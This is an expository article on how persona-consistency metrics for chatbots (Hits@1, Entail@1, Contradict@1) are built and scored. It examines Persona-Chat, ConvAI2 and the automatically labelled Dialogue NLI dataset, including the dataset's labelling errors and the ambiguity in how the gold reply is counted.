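# Measuring contradiction and entailment in chatbot replies: the Hits@1, Entail@1 and Contradict@1 metrics

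## Personas, inference between sentences, and the ranking of replies

Hits@1, Entail@1 and Contradict@1 are three scores for chatbots that play a character. A tester gives the chatbot a short description of a person (a persona), a conversation, and a list of possible next replies (the candidates). Some candidates agree with the persona and some contradict it. The scores measure how often the chatbot ranks each kind of candidate first. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) introduced Entail@1 and Contradict@1 to address the limits of Hits@1, an older score.

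### Chatbots that contradict themselves

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a neural network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before it. When a person asked the network what its job was, it answered that it was a lawyer. The person then asked "what do you do?", and it answered that it was a doctor. Either reply would be fine alone, but together they are inconsistent. Vinyals and Le had expected such lapses, since their simple model had no component for preventing them.

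Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, trained a network on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation, and it did worse. Asked three questions about where it lived, it named Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and it gave its age as 16 and then as 18. The researchers attribute this to such systems selecting the most likely reply, which amounts to a consensus of everyone in the training data. Those people live in many places, so a small change in the wording of a question can make a different answer the most likely.

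### Persona-Chat

One remedy is to write the character down. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to invent 1,155 personas, each made up of at least five short sentences like "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming." They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has 162,064 utterances in 10,907 dialogues. In one dialogue, a worker whose persona has four children and loves *Game of Thrones* mentions being about to watch the show with the children and, when asked, says they are 10 to 21 years old. The partner, whose persona likes Cheetos, has no children and little time for television.

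Zhang and colleagues worried that workers would paste persona sentences into the chat, so their software rejected messages that copied them. They also had other workers reword every persona to remove the overlap in vocabulary, and this rewording affects the scores. For example, "I am on a diet now" became "I need to lose weight".

A chatbot built on this data receives its persona sentences along with the conversation so far, so it can contradict its persona without contradicting anything it has said. Suppose the persona includes "I have a dog", but the chatbot says in its first reply that it has no pets and sticks to that story. Its partner, who cannot see the persona, would notice nothing wrong. The subtitle network that called itself a lawyer and then a doctor had no persona, so it contradicted only its own earlier words. Welleck and colleagues call contradictions of the persona "persona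 consistency errors" and contradictions of earlier replies "consistency errors".

Entail@1 and Contradict@1 compare replies only with the persona, so they don't measure factual errors about the world. The subtitle network also generated a reply saying that a spider has three legs, which contradicts neither a persona nor its earlier replies. Most persona facts are fictional, so a chatbot is right to claim four children if its persona has four.

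### Entailment, neutrality and contradiction

Checking a reply against a persona sentence can be treated as natural language inference (NLI), an existing task in language research. In NLI, a person or a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) asked crowdworkers to read a photo caption and write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The standard is what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is looser than formal logic.

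Welleck and colleagues carried the three labels over to sentences from Persona-Chat:

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (of music) "it helps me focus for my chess tournaments" | "i like to play chess" |
| Neutral | "my vehicle is older model car" | "i have pets" |
| Contradiction | "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" | "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden" |

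The order of the two sentences can matter. "I have a dog" entails "I have a pet", but the reverse does not hold, because the pet may be a cat.

Whether two sentences contradict each other also depends on what they refer to. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Persona sentences avoid part of this difficulty because "I" is the same character in both. But a person could be both a lawyer and a doctor, and Welleck and colleagues still count that pair as a contradiction, because they extend the word to any two utterances that the same persona would be unlikely to produce. Another of their examples is looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. The "contradict" in Contradict@1 has this wider sense.

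People do not always agree on the labels. When Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements on each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three annotators agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. Those pairs were photo captions, and chat may be harder or easier to label, but any dataset of this kind is likely to contain some borderline cases.

### Ranking candidate replies

If a chatbot writes freely, someone has to judge every reply. Ranking avoids this because a computer can check whether the system chose the right reply from a list. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (Lowe, Serban and colleagues, 2016) examines a test in which the system receives a recorded conversation up to some point and a list of candidate replies. One is the gold reply, which the human speaker gave at that point. The others, called distractors, come from elsewhere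 in the corpus. The system has to pick out the gold reply.

Any model that can attach a number to a candidate can take this test. Some chatbots work by retrieving stored replies, so they rank candidates already. A chatbot that composes its replies word by word can do it too, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to any sentence someone hands it. The usual way to express this is perplexity. For a reply of *m* tokens,

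$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the persona, the conversation and the earlier tokens of the reply. Take a reply of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4: on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means a likelier reply. The averaging matters because a long reply would otherwise lose to a short one merely for having more factors to multiply.

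Even people can't be expected to score perfectly on such a test. Lowe and colleagues gave volunteers and paid workers five candidates per question, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The paid workers found the gold reply in 65.9% of film dialogues and 74.1% of Twitter exchanges. Lowe and colleagues suggest that film lines are often short and generic, and warn that a randomly drawn line may happen to be a reasonable reply.

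### ConvAI2 and hits@1/20

The ranking test became a public yardstick for persona chatbots through ConvAI2, a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe. Teams trained on Persona-Chat, and the organisers tested their entries on 1,015 new dialogues with 100 new personas. They computed perplexity, a measure of word overlap with the gold reply called F1, and hits@1/20:

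$$\text{hits@1/20} = \frac{\text{number of test turns on which the gold reply ranks first}}{\text{number of test turns}}$$

Each list holds the gold reply and 19 random distractors, so guessing scores 5%. (The competition report prints "N=19" where its own definition calls for 20, apparently counting the distractors alone. Its perplexity formula also lacks the minus sign and the exponential.)

On hits@1/20, a standard word-by-word generator scored 12.6% and a baseline that ranked stored replies scored 55.2%. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) presents the system from the company Hugging Face, which scored 80.7% and also led on perplexity and F1. But when crowdworkers chatted with the finalists and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4, Hugging Face came second with 2.68. The winner, Lost in Conversation, got 3.11, although it had scored only 17.1% on hits@1/20. Dinan and colleagues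 tentatively attribute Hugging Face's lower rating to its bot asking too many questions.

### Why a high score need not mean a consistent chatbot

The 19 wrong replies are drawn at random from other dialogues, so hardly any of them contradict the persona. If the conversation is about dogs and the persona includes "I have a dog", the wrong replies might be about nursing school, pizza or the weather. A model can then find the gold reply by matching the topic, without checking whether a reply agrees with the persona.

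There is good evidence that models rely on such matching. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, trained a ranking model with random wrong replies on a different set of dialogues. It picked the right reply out of six 84.9% of the time when the five wrong replies were random, but only 68.4% of the time when people had written them to stay on topic. Those on-topic replies can have faults other than contradiction, so the drop does not measure insensitivity to contradiction specifically. The ConvAI2 organisers ran a cruder test by adding the partner's last message to the list of candidates. Most models scored lower, even though repeating that message is almost never a sensible reply.

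The results with reworded personas support the same conclusion. The best ranking model of Zhang and colleagues had a hits@1 of 0.349 without a persona, 0.511 with the original persona and 0.351 with the reworded one. Nearly all of the benefit had come from words that the original persona and the gold reply shared.

People who chatted with that model hardly noticed the benefit of a persona either, even though it had raised Hits@1 by almost half. They rated the model's consistency at 3.36 out of 5 without a persona and 3.44 with one, compared with 4.36 for human partners. Given 100 dialogues per model and the spread of the ratings, the standard error of the 0.08 difference is roughly 0.19, so the difference could easily be noise.

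Better distractors would fix only part of this, because hits@1 treats all wrong choices alike. Suppose the persona has four children, the partner asks about family, and the gold reply gives the children's ages. A chatbot that ranks "I have four kids, they keep me busy" first scores zero for that turn, just as it would for "I never wanted children" or a remark about the bus timetable. Hugging Face's system missed the gold reply on 19.3% of turns, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether those misses were harmless paraphrases or worse errors.

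Whatever the distractors, ranking replies also doesn't test whether a model stays consistent with what it said earlier, because at every turn the model reads a conversation between two people that doesn't include its own earlier choices. This consistency mattered in live conversation, where Dinan and colleagues report that even the best entries often failed to stay consistent over a few turns. One bot claimed to be a professional runner and then said it was not very athletic. Another said it was a snowboard instructor and then that it worked for a food company.

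### Labelling the wrong answers

Lowe and colleagues noted that the tester controls how hard a ranking test is by choosing the false replies, which can be random or deliberately confusing. Welleck and colleagues chose theirs to distinguish between kinds of mistakes. Each of their lists has 31 candidates: the gold reply, ten that entail a persona sentence, ten that contradict one, and ten random ones. The labels come from facts that annotators had already attached to the sentences, so the test can be run without an NLI program. If the chatbot doesn't rank the gold reply first, the label of its top choice shows which kind of mistake it made. A reply about the four kids who keep their parent busy now counts towards Entail@1, and "I never wanted children" counts towards Contradict@1.

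The labels revealed a weakness that hits@1/20 scores had given little reason to suspect. In *Will I Sound Like Me?*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) tested three of the strongest Persona-Chat models, including TransferTransfo, on these lists. All three ranked a contradicting reply first much more often than the gold reply. The models ranked replies by perplexity and the lists were harder, so these figures are not comparable with the 80.7% from ConvAI2.

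## How fact triples produce the labels

Welleck and colleagues labelled in advance which replies in the 31-candidate test count as contradictions, and nearly all of the labelling was automatic. Crowdworkers wrote down the main fact in each persona sentence. A program attached those facts to chat messages, then labelled pairs of sentences by comparing their facts. This produced Dialogue NLI, a dataset of about 343,000 labelled pairs. Many of the labels are wrong because of how the program works.

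### One fact per persona sentence

Each fact is a triple $(e_1, r, e_2)$ of an entity, a relation and a second entity. "I have a pet dog" becomes (i, have_pet, dog). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, produced one triple for each of 10,832 persona sentences.

A worker first picked the relation from a menu of 59, including like_music, has_profession, marital_status and a catch-all "other". That choice determined the next menus, because a schema fixes which kinds of entity each relation can join (have_pet joins a person to an animal). The worker could also pick a number from an optional menu, and the software put it in front of the second entity, so three sisters became "3 sister". If none of the listed entities fitted, the worker could type one into a text box.

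Many persona sentences state more than one fact, and the triple leaves out the second. In Hugging Face's *dialogue nli*, a public copy of the dataset that shows the triples next to the sentences, "i have a wife and two kids" has the triple (i, marital_status, married), which omits the children. Workers also made clear mistakes. One annotated "i work as a tech" as being a teacher. In another row of the Hugging Face copy, "i only eat plants" is annotated as attending high school, so the dataset labels it as contradicting "i took ballet lessons when i was young".

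### How chat messages inherit facts

Welleck and colleagues did not ask people to annotate the chat messages (utterances). Their program instead takes a persona sentence $p$ with its triple and collects every utterance by speakers who had $p$ in their persona. It attaches the triple to an utterance $u$ if $e_2$ occurs in $u$ as a substring, or if the two sentences are similar enough in their words:

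$$\text{sim}(u,p) = \frac{v(u)\cdot v(p)}{\lVert v(u)\rVert\,\lVert v(p)\rVert} \ge 0.9$$

Here $v$ is a weighted average of the word vectors in a sentence, with rare words weighted more than common ones like "my". A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word appears, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way.

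The substring condition often works. If a speaker's persona includes a pet dog, the program correctly labels the message "No, but my dog sometimes does" with (i, have_pet, dog) because it contains "dog". The program only looks at speakers who were playing that persona, which helps because a speaker who was told to love country music and then mentions it is probably expressing that preference.

But the condition doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. If that speaker asks "do you like country music?", the question gets the triple (i, like_music, country) because it contains "country", although it asserts nothing about the speaker. This seems to have happened in practice. Welleck and colleagues illustrate their test with a persona that includes "i love country music", and the candidates include that same question. Their figure doesn't show which group the question belongs to, but a randomly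 drawn message would seldom be about country music. Denials have the same problem, because "I don't have a dog any more" contains "dog" just as "I have a dog" does.

The matched substring can also be part of a longer word. In the Hugging Face copy, "diabetics can die if that stuff goes wrong" is labelled as entailing "i am diabetic" because it contains "diabetic". The message "you seem talented" contains "talent", so the program attributes the talent to the speaker. Another speaker said "nice you can dance with a fat cat", and a row of the Hugging Face copy lists dancing as that speaker's favourite activity.

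The similarity condition can also match a message to the wrong triple. One message reads "sushi is also my favorite food", but its triple in the Hugging Face copy gives pizza as the favourite. The word "pizza" isn't in the message, so the match must have come from the word vectors. Two sentences that differ only in naming sushi or pizza are very similar by this measure, even though they give the persona different favourite foods.

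The workers' menu had no relation for not having something, so Welleck and colleagues extracted these facts by matching a pattern against the parsed grammatical structure of each sentence. This method can apply a "not" to the wrong words. A speaker in the Hugging Face copy wrote "i do not have kids yet , just 2 cats", and the program recorded (i, not_have, cat). The message then counts as contradicting "i own 3 cats". The number of cats does differ, but the label is based on the incorrect record that the speaker has none.

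People wrote the triples, but a program matched them to utterances. Later researchers have sometimes assumed that people did both. DeLucia, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Using Natural Language Inference to Improve Persona Extraction from Dialogue*, describe the dataset as manually annotated pairs, and *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue* (2021) describes each utterance as paired with a manually annotated triple. Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Getting To Know You*, correctly attribute the matching to a program and list it as a drawback because it adds noise and leaves many utterances without any triple.

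To match more utterances, Wu and colleagues then replaced the substring and similarity conditions with a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI. Crowdworkers judged that the attached facts could be inferred from the utterances in 79.8% of cases. That figure is for Wu and colleagues' own matching, so it only suggests how hard it is to match facts to utterances correctly by automatic means.

### From triples to labels

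Once sentences have triples, the program can label pairs of sentences from the triples alone. Welleck and colleagues used seven methods, shown here with the number of training pairs from each and examples from their paper, some of them shortened.

| Method | Label | Premise | Hypothesis | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching triple | Entailment | "it helps me focus for my chess tournaments" (i, like_activity, chess) | "i like to play chess" (i, like_activity, chess) | 100,000 |
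| Miscellaneous utterance | Neutral | "how are you today?" (no triple) | "i drink espresso" (i, like_drink, espresso) | 50,000 |
| Persona pairing | Neutral | "i love spain so much" (i, like_goto, spain) | "i think i will retire in a few years" (i, want_do, retire) | 30,000 |
| Relation swap | Neutral | "my vehicle is older model car" (i, have_vehicle, car) | "i have pets" (i, have_pet, pets) | 20,000 |
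| Relation swap | Contradiction | "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" (i, dislike, cooking) | "i like to cook with food i grow" (i, like_activity, cooking) | 21,716 |
| Entity swap | Contradiction | "height is missing from my stature" (i, physical_attribute, short) | "i am 7 foot tall" (i, physical_attribute, tall) | 78,394 |
| Changed number | Contradiction | "i have a brother and 3 sisters" (i, have_family, 3 sister) | "i have a brother and four sisters" (i, have_family, 4 sister) | 10,000 |

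The resulting dataset has 310,110 training pairs and another 16,500 each for validation and testing. Most pairs join an utterance to a persona sentence, and most of the rest join two persona sentences.

Persona pairing relies on the fact that people who write a persona rarely repeat or contradict themselves. If one persona contains both a love of Spain and a wish to retire, the two facts are presumably compatible and independent. The program then pairs every sentence that has the first triple with every sentence that has the second, including sentences by other people. Relation swaps need a list of relation pairs drawn up beforehand. Having a vehicle and having a pet are on the list as independent, while liking something and disliking it are on the list as contradictory. For a changed number, the program copies a sentence and replaces the number with a random one. (Welleck and colleagues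 also write that humans produced all the sentences in the dataset, which isn't quite true of these copies.)

The label depends almost entirely on the triples. When Welleck and colleagues gave a classifier the triples instead of the sentences, it reproduced 99.7% of the labels in their human-checked test set. A worker's choice between two reasonable relations can therefore reverse a label. In the Hugging Face copy, "i work at an insurance firm" entails "i own a store that sells sweets" because workers annotated both as (i, job_status, employed). If they had picked has_profession and named the two jobs, the same pair would have been a contradiction. Being in medical school also entails going to a Catholic high school there, because both sentences have the triple for being a student. But attending college contradicts being in high school if the workers recorded the kind of school.

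"Entailment" here also lacks the direction it has in ordinary NLI. Sharing a triple is symmetric, so if one sentence entails another, the reverse is also true. "I play guitar in my spare time" and "i play the violin" entail each other in the Hugging Face copy because both were mapped to the ability to play an instrument. The label is better read as "mentions the same annotated fact".

Most errors in the neutral pairs come from facts that the program missed. It treats an utterance without a triple as unrelated to every persona sentence, so the message "i am a plumber and you", which has no triple in the Hugging Face copy, would be labelled neutral when paired with a persona sentence about any profession. Another row on the same page pairs "good morning , i am pete the truck driver here" with "i am a truck driver". One triple has "driver" and the other "truck driver", so the program treated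 them as independent facts and labelled the pair neutral.

Some rows don't fit the published method. In a contradiction by relation swap, the two triples should have the same second entity, or one entity should be broader than the other, as "siblings" is broader than "sisters". But the Hugging Face copy labels a statement that the speaker has no pets as contradicting "i take medication". This may be a bug in the program.

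### Unlikely together or impossible together

Some odd contradictions result from the broad definition Welleck and colleagues chose rather than from an error in the program. They count any two statements as a contradiction if one persona is unlikely to make both.

A strictly logical test would miss most of the lapses that people find jarring in a chatbot, because almost any two statements about a person can both be true given a suitable story. A chatbot that says it is a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in the next has almost certainly lost track of its character, rather than playing someone with both qualifications.

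The program, however, applies fixed rules rather than estimating what a persona is likely to say. For 26 relations, including has_profession, employed_by_general, previous_profession, nationality and most of the favourites, it counts any change of the second entity as a contradiction. For physical and personal attributes, it uses pairs of opposites from the dictionary database WordNet and a short list of additions, such as blonde and brunette. Counting any change as a contradiction comes close to the definition for some relations. Someone whose favourite colour is blue, to use the example in *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue*, will seldom say that it is green.

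Pairs of jobs are harder to judge. The Hugging Face copy labels it a contradiction to be a server on the weekends and an airline pilot, or to do construction work during the summers and be a doctor. Both combinations are possible, but they're unusual enough that the broad definition arguably covers them. It doesn't cover a waitress who is also a professional musician, which is a common combination, but the Hugging Face copy has that pair labeled a contradiction too, because the program treats all pairs of professions alike.

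Previous professions are a worse problem, since most people have had several. Someone can be both a former nurse and a former child actor, but the Hugging Face copy labels the sentences stating these two facts as a contradiction. Even the relation for current jobs is sometimes used for past ones. In the Hugging Face copy, "My last job was good to , i was a lawyer" has the triple (i, has_profession, lawyer), so it counts as contradicting a sentence that says the speaker is a teacher now.

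Other contradiction labels are wrong on any definition, because the two sentences support each other. In the same Hugging Face rows, "i teach at a school" is labeled as contradicting "i work with students", because one triple has "teacher" as the profession and the other has "students". A statement that the speaker is short is labeled as contradicting "i wish i were taller". The Hugging Face copy also labels going to school for a degree as contradicting majoring in geology at Alabama University, although the second is a more specific version of the first. These errors come from comparing entities as strings, which treats different strings as different facts even if one describes or includes the other.

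### What three annotators made of the test pairs

Welleck and colleagues did measure the noise in one part of the dataset. They had crowdworkers give three fresh labels to each of the 16,500 test pairs and kept a pair if at least two of the three agreed with the program. The 12,376 pairs that survived, about 75%, make up a cleaner test set called Test Gold. Its size by method shows where the program does badly:

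| Method | Label | Test pairs | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching triple, utterance and persona sentence | Entailment | 4,500 | 3,712 | 82% |
| Matching triple, two persona sentences | Entailment | 900 | 615 | 68% |
| Miscellaneous utterance | Neutral | 3,000 | 2,282 | 76% |
| Persona pairing | Neutral | 2,000 | 1,466 | 73% |
| Relation swap | Neutral | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| Relation swap | Contradiction | 472 | 323 | 68% |
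| Entity swap | Contradiction | 4,228 | 2,837 | 67% |
| Changed number | Contradiction | 1,000 | 881 | 88% |

Taken by label, the annotators confirmed 80% of the entailments, 74% of the neutral pairs and 71% of the contradictions.

Some rejected pairs had correct labels, because annotators make mistakes too, but mistakes can't plausibly explain a loss of this size. If all of the program's labels were right and annotators erred independently at the same rate $q$, a pair would be kept with probability $(1-q)^3 + 3q(1-q)^2$. This equals 75% only if $q$ is about one third. In Bowman and colleagues' photo-caption data, all five annotators agreed on 58% of pairs, which suggests an error rate nearer one in ten. At that rate, annotators would wrongly reject about 3% of pairs. The comparison is rough, because chat differs from captions and some pairs are harder than others, but most of the rejected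 quarter probably had labels that people wouldn't give.

It is less clear why annotators would reject the labels, because Welleck and colleagues don't report the instructions for this task. Annotators who took "contradiction" in its stricter, everyday sense would have rejected the nurse who was once an actor and the lawyer who is a doctor. The low rate of agreement for entity swaps is therefore partly a disagreement about the definition. That disagreement doesn't explain why annotators would reject entailment and neutral pairs.

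In the table, entailment pairs made of two persona sentences did worse than those with an utterance (68% against 82%), even though workers had annotated the persona sentences by hand and the program had only inferred the utterances' triples. The likely cause is overly broad triples. Two persona sentences can share (i, job_status, employed) and have nothing else in common, whereas an utterance that shares a substring with a persona sentence often repeats its wording, so the pair is an easy entailment.

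Changed numbers did best, which makes sense, since the two sentences are identical apart from the number.

Some of the pairs that survived aren't easy, judging by the examples Welleck and colleagues give. "I am a hopeless bookworm" entails reading in one's spare time, and saying that one eats only vegan food contradicts "i eat ham". Both labels look right, but recognizing that takes some knowledge of the world.

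Annotators did not check the training and validation pairs in this way. Hugging Face's description of the released files lists columns for three annotators only in the verified test set. The training data also has a larger share of the unreliable kinds of pair than the test set does. If annotators accepted each kind of training pair at the same rate as in the test set, they would keep 72% of the labels and reject roughly 85,000 of the 310,110 that classifiers learn from.

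### The 31 candidates

Test Gold consists of sentence pairs and is separate from the lists that chatbots rank. For those lists, Welleck and colleagues selected candidates by triple. An entailing candidate has the same triple as the gold reply, and a contradicting candidate has a triple they specified as contradictory, such as (i, not_have, dog) against (i, have_pet, dog). They report no human check of the selection, either in the paper or on the project page where they offer the dataset and evaluation sets for download.

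The candidates are especially prone to matching errors because they are all utterances. People annotated the persona sentences, but a substring match, word-vector similarity or a parser pattern links each candidate to its fact.

The best available guide to the quality of the candidates' labels is therefore the part of the checked test data that pairs an utterance with a persona sentence. In that part, annotators confirmed 82% of the entailment labels produced by matching triples and 66% of the contradiction labels produced by relation swap, the method used in the dog example. If the same rates held for the candidates, people would agree with the labels on about eight of the ten entailing replies in a typical list and six or seven of the ten contradicting ones. The true rates could be higher or lower because the lists draw on a narrower range of facts.

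Mislabelled candidates can make a chatbot score worse or better than it should. For a persona that owns a cat, the message about having no kids yet, "just 2 cats", would be a good reply. But its triple makes it eligible as a contradicting candidate, and ranking it first would then count as an error. A chatbot whose persona loves country music could also earn credit for entailment by asking its partner about country music. Every chatbot ranks the same lists, so these errors distort comparisons between chatbots less than they distort Contradict@1 when it is read as the share of top-ranked replies that a person would find contradictory.

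## The 31-candidate test and the arithmetic of the three scores

Once chat messages have triples, a program can build a ranking test by looking up which messages share a fact and which contradict each other. Welleck and colleagues searched the validation part of Persona-Chat, which developers keep out of training, for replies with a triple of interest, such as (i, like_music, country). They kept a reply if a sentence in the speaker's persona had the same triple. Each test item contains the persona, the conversation up to that point and the reply, which serves as the gold reply.

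### From one reply to 31 candidates

Suppose the persona includes "i have a dog", with the triple (i, have_pet, dog), and the gold reply is "my dog and i just got back from the park". The other 30 candidates are messages that people wrote elsewhere:

- Ten are entailing, such as "i have a dog named max". They share the triple of the gold reply, and therefore of the persona sentence.
- Ten are contradicting, such as "i don't have a dog, i'm allergic", with the triple (i, not_have, dog).
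- Ten are random and can be about anything. Kim and colleagues call them neutral, but a random message about someone's children may well contradict a persona without any, and it would still count as neutral.

The entailing candidates come from both the validation and the training conversations, so the training data of a chatbot trained on Persona-Chat includes some of them, but not the gold reply. If the chatbot ranks replies by likelihood, it may rank those candidates higher. Welleck and colleagues don't say where the contradicting candidates come from, so it's hard to tell which score would benefit.

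They built three sets of such items and called them Haves, Likes and Attributes. They don't list the relations in each set, but the names suggest possessions, tastes and personal characteristics. Later researchers use one pooled set. Kim and colleagues count 542 dialogues in it, as do Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who ran it on versions of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. (A "dialogue" here is really one turn of a conversation, so a single conversation can supply several.)

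The 542 dialogues may not be exactly the ones used for the original results. Welleck and colleagues report percentages for each set but not the sizes of the sets. The smallest sizes that reproduce all of their percentages are 268 for Haves, 267 for Likes and 88 for Attributes, or 623 in total. Perhaps the released version was trimmed, or someone removed duplicates when pooling the sets.

### Looking up the label of the top choice

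The chatbot gives each of the 31 candidates a number, such as a perplexity. A program ranks the candidates by that number and looks up the label of the top candidate, so no NLI classifier runs at this stage.

Welleck and colleagues also trained NLI classifiers and used one to push contradicting replies down a chatbot's ranking. In that experiment, the classifier is part of the system being tested, and the scores still come from the fixed labels.

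Because the labels are fixed, two laboratories that test the same chatbot on the same lists should get the same scores, whereas a score that depends on a classifier changes whenever someone replaces the classifier with a better one. However, the test only works for these candidates, because a reply that the chatbot writes itself has no triple and so no label.

For dialogue $i$, let $T_k(i)$ be the $k$ candidates that the chatbot ranks highest, $g_i$ the gold reply, $E_i$ the entailing candidates and $C_i$ the contradicting ones. With $N$ dialogues,

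$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g_i \in T_k(i)\right]$$

$$\text{Entail@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|T_k(i)\cap E_i|}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{Contradict@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|T_k(i)\cap C_i|}{k}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the gold reply is among the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. The fractions in the other two formulas are the shares of the top $k$ candidates that entail or contradict, respectively. If a dialogue has one entailing and one contradicting candidate in its top two, it adds one half to the sums for both Entail@2 and Contradict@2.

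Hits@$k$ never falls as $k$ grows, and it reaches 100% at $k=31$. But Contradict@31 is 10/31 for every chatbot, because the top 31 candidates are the whole list. Welleck and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Shea and Yu all report results at $k=1$, where each score is a percentage of dialogues.

Here is an invented example with five dialogues:

| Persona sentence | Candidate that the chatbot ranks first | Label |
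|---|---|---|
| "i have a dog" | "my dog and i just got back from the park" | Gold |
| "i like to cook" | "i made a big pot of chili tonight" | Gold |
| "i love country music" | "country is all i listen to" | Entailing |
| "i am tall" | "i'm so short i need a stool in the kitchen" | Contradicting |
| "i have two sisters" | "did you see the game last night?" | Random |

Hits@1 is 2/5, or 40%, and Contradict@1 is 1/5, or 20%. The share of random first choices is also 20%. Kim and colleagues call this share Neutral@1, and Shea and Yu call it Rand@1.

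If $E_i$ doesn't include the gold reply, Entail@1 is 20% and the four scores add up to 100%. If $E_i$ includes the gold reply, Entail@1 is 60%, because the two gold replies count towards both Hits@1 and Entail@1.

### What guessing would score

A chatbot that ranked the 31 candidates at random would put the gold reply first in one dialogue out of 31. A more useful comparison may be a chatbot that recognises the topic but ignores whether a reply agrees with the persona, and so discards the ten random candidates and guesses among the remaining 21.

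| Score | Guessing among all 31 | Guessing among the 21 on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Entail@1 without the gold reply | 32.3% | 47.6% |
| Entail@1 with the gold reply | 35.5% | 52.4% |
| Contradict@1 | 32.3% | 47.6% |
| Neutral@1 | 32.3% | 0% |

If a chatbot gets much better at picking on-topic replies, its Contradict@1 can rise from 32.3% to 47.6% even if it favors contradictions no more than before. A chatbot that avoids irrelevant replies and is slightly better than chance at avoiding contradictions could have a Contradict@1 of 40%, which is a worse score than random guessing would get.

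A simpler check is to compare Contradict@1 with Entail@1, leaving the gold reply out of Entail@1. This check doesn't depend on how well the chatbot finds the topic. Each list has ten entailing and ten contradicting candidates, so a chatbot that ignored agreement should rank the two kinds first about equally often. Published tables don't always give Entail@1 without the gold reply.

### Does the gold reply count as entailing?

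Welleck and colleagues tested a key-value memory network, the type of ranking model that had performed best in Zhang and colleagues' Persona-Chat experiments. The first three rows below are the scores Welleck and colleagues published, in percent, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Haves | Likes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 | 30.2 | 16.9 | 35.2 |
| Entail@1 | 55.2 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
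| Contradict@1 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| Sum of the three | 117.9 | 112.4 | 130.7 |
| Entail@1 minus Hits@1 | 25.0 | 61.0 | 52.3 |
| 100 minus Entail@1 and Contradict@1 | 12.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The three scores add up to more than 100 in all three sets, both before and after re-ranking. Only one candidate can come first in each dialogue, so this would be impossible if each score counted a separate kind of candidate. Some first choices must therefore count towards two scores, and the only plausible overlap is that the gold reply counts towards Entail@1 as well as Hits@1.

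This is an inference from the numbers, because the paper's wording is ambiguous. Welleck and colleagues list the gold reply separately from the ten "entailment candidates" and define Entail@$k$ as the proportion of the top $k$ that are entailment candidates, which seems to exclude the gold reply. But they also call Entail@$k$ a more permissive version of Hits@$k$, and a more permissive score ought to count everything the stricter one counts. A misprint in an early draft can't explain the sums, since the 2019 conference proceedings have the same figures as the preprint.

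Kim and colleagues count differently. For TransferTransfo they report a Hits@1 of 11.1%, an Entail@1 of 26.4% and a Contradict@1 of 46.5%, which add up to 84.0%. A sum below 100% is consistent with counting the gold reply separately from the entailing candidates, but doesn't prove that they did. If they also counted the gold reply as entailing, the sum could still be below 100%, as long as the chatbot ranked random candidates first more often than gold ones.

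Another row of their results shows that not every gold reply counts as entailing. A variant of the chatbot Blender scores 32.7% on Hits@1 but only 27.7% on Entail@1. If every gold reply counted as entailing, Entail@1 would be at least as high as Hits@1.

Shea and Yu report all four scores, and each row adds up to 100, within 0.1 for rounding. With 542 dialogues, their percentages convert into whole numbers. The unmodified BlenderBot 3 ranked the gold reply first in 144 dialogues, an entailing one in 160, a random one in 72 and a contradicting one in 166, for a total of 542. The counts in the other three rows also add up to 542, so Shea and Yu must have left the gold reply out of Entail@1. Yet they describe the score much as Welleck and colleagues do, as the share of first choices with the same triple as the gold reply, and call it a more lenient Hits@1.

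The scoring programs would be a better way to settle the matter, but the project page of Welleck and colleagues doesn't link to any. Kim and colleagues followed the evaluation in ParlAI, an open-source framework for dialogue research. The Dialogue NLI entry on ParlAI's *Tasks* page links to code, but the current code wouldn't prove how Welleck and colleagues counted in 2018, so the tables are more direct evidence.

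Converting between the two conventions only takes Hits@1:

$$\text{Entail@1 with gold} = \text{Entail@1 without gold} + \text{Hits@1}$$

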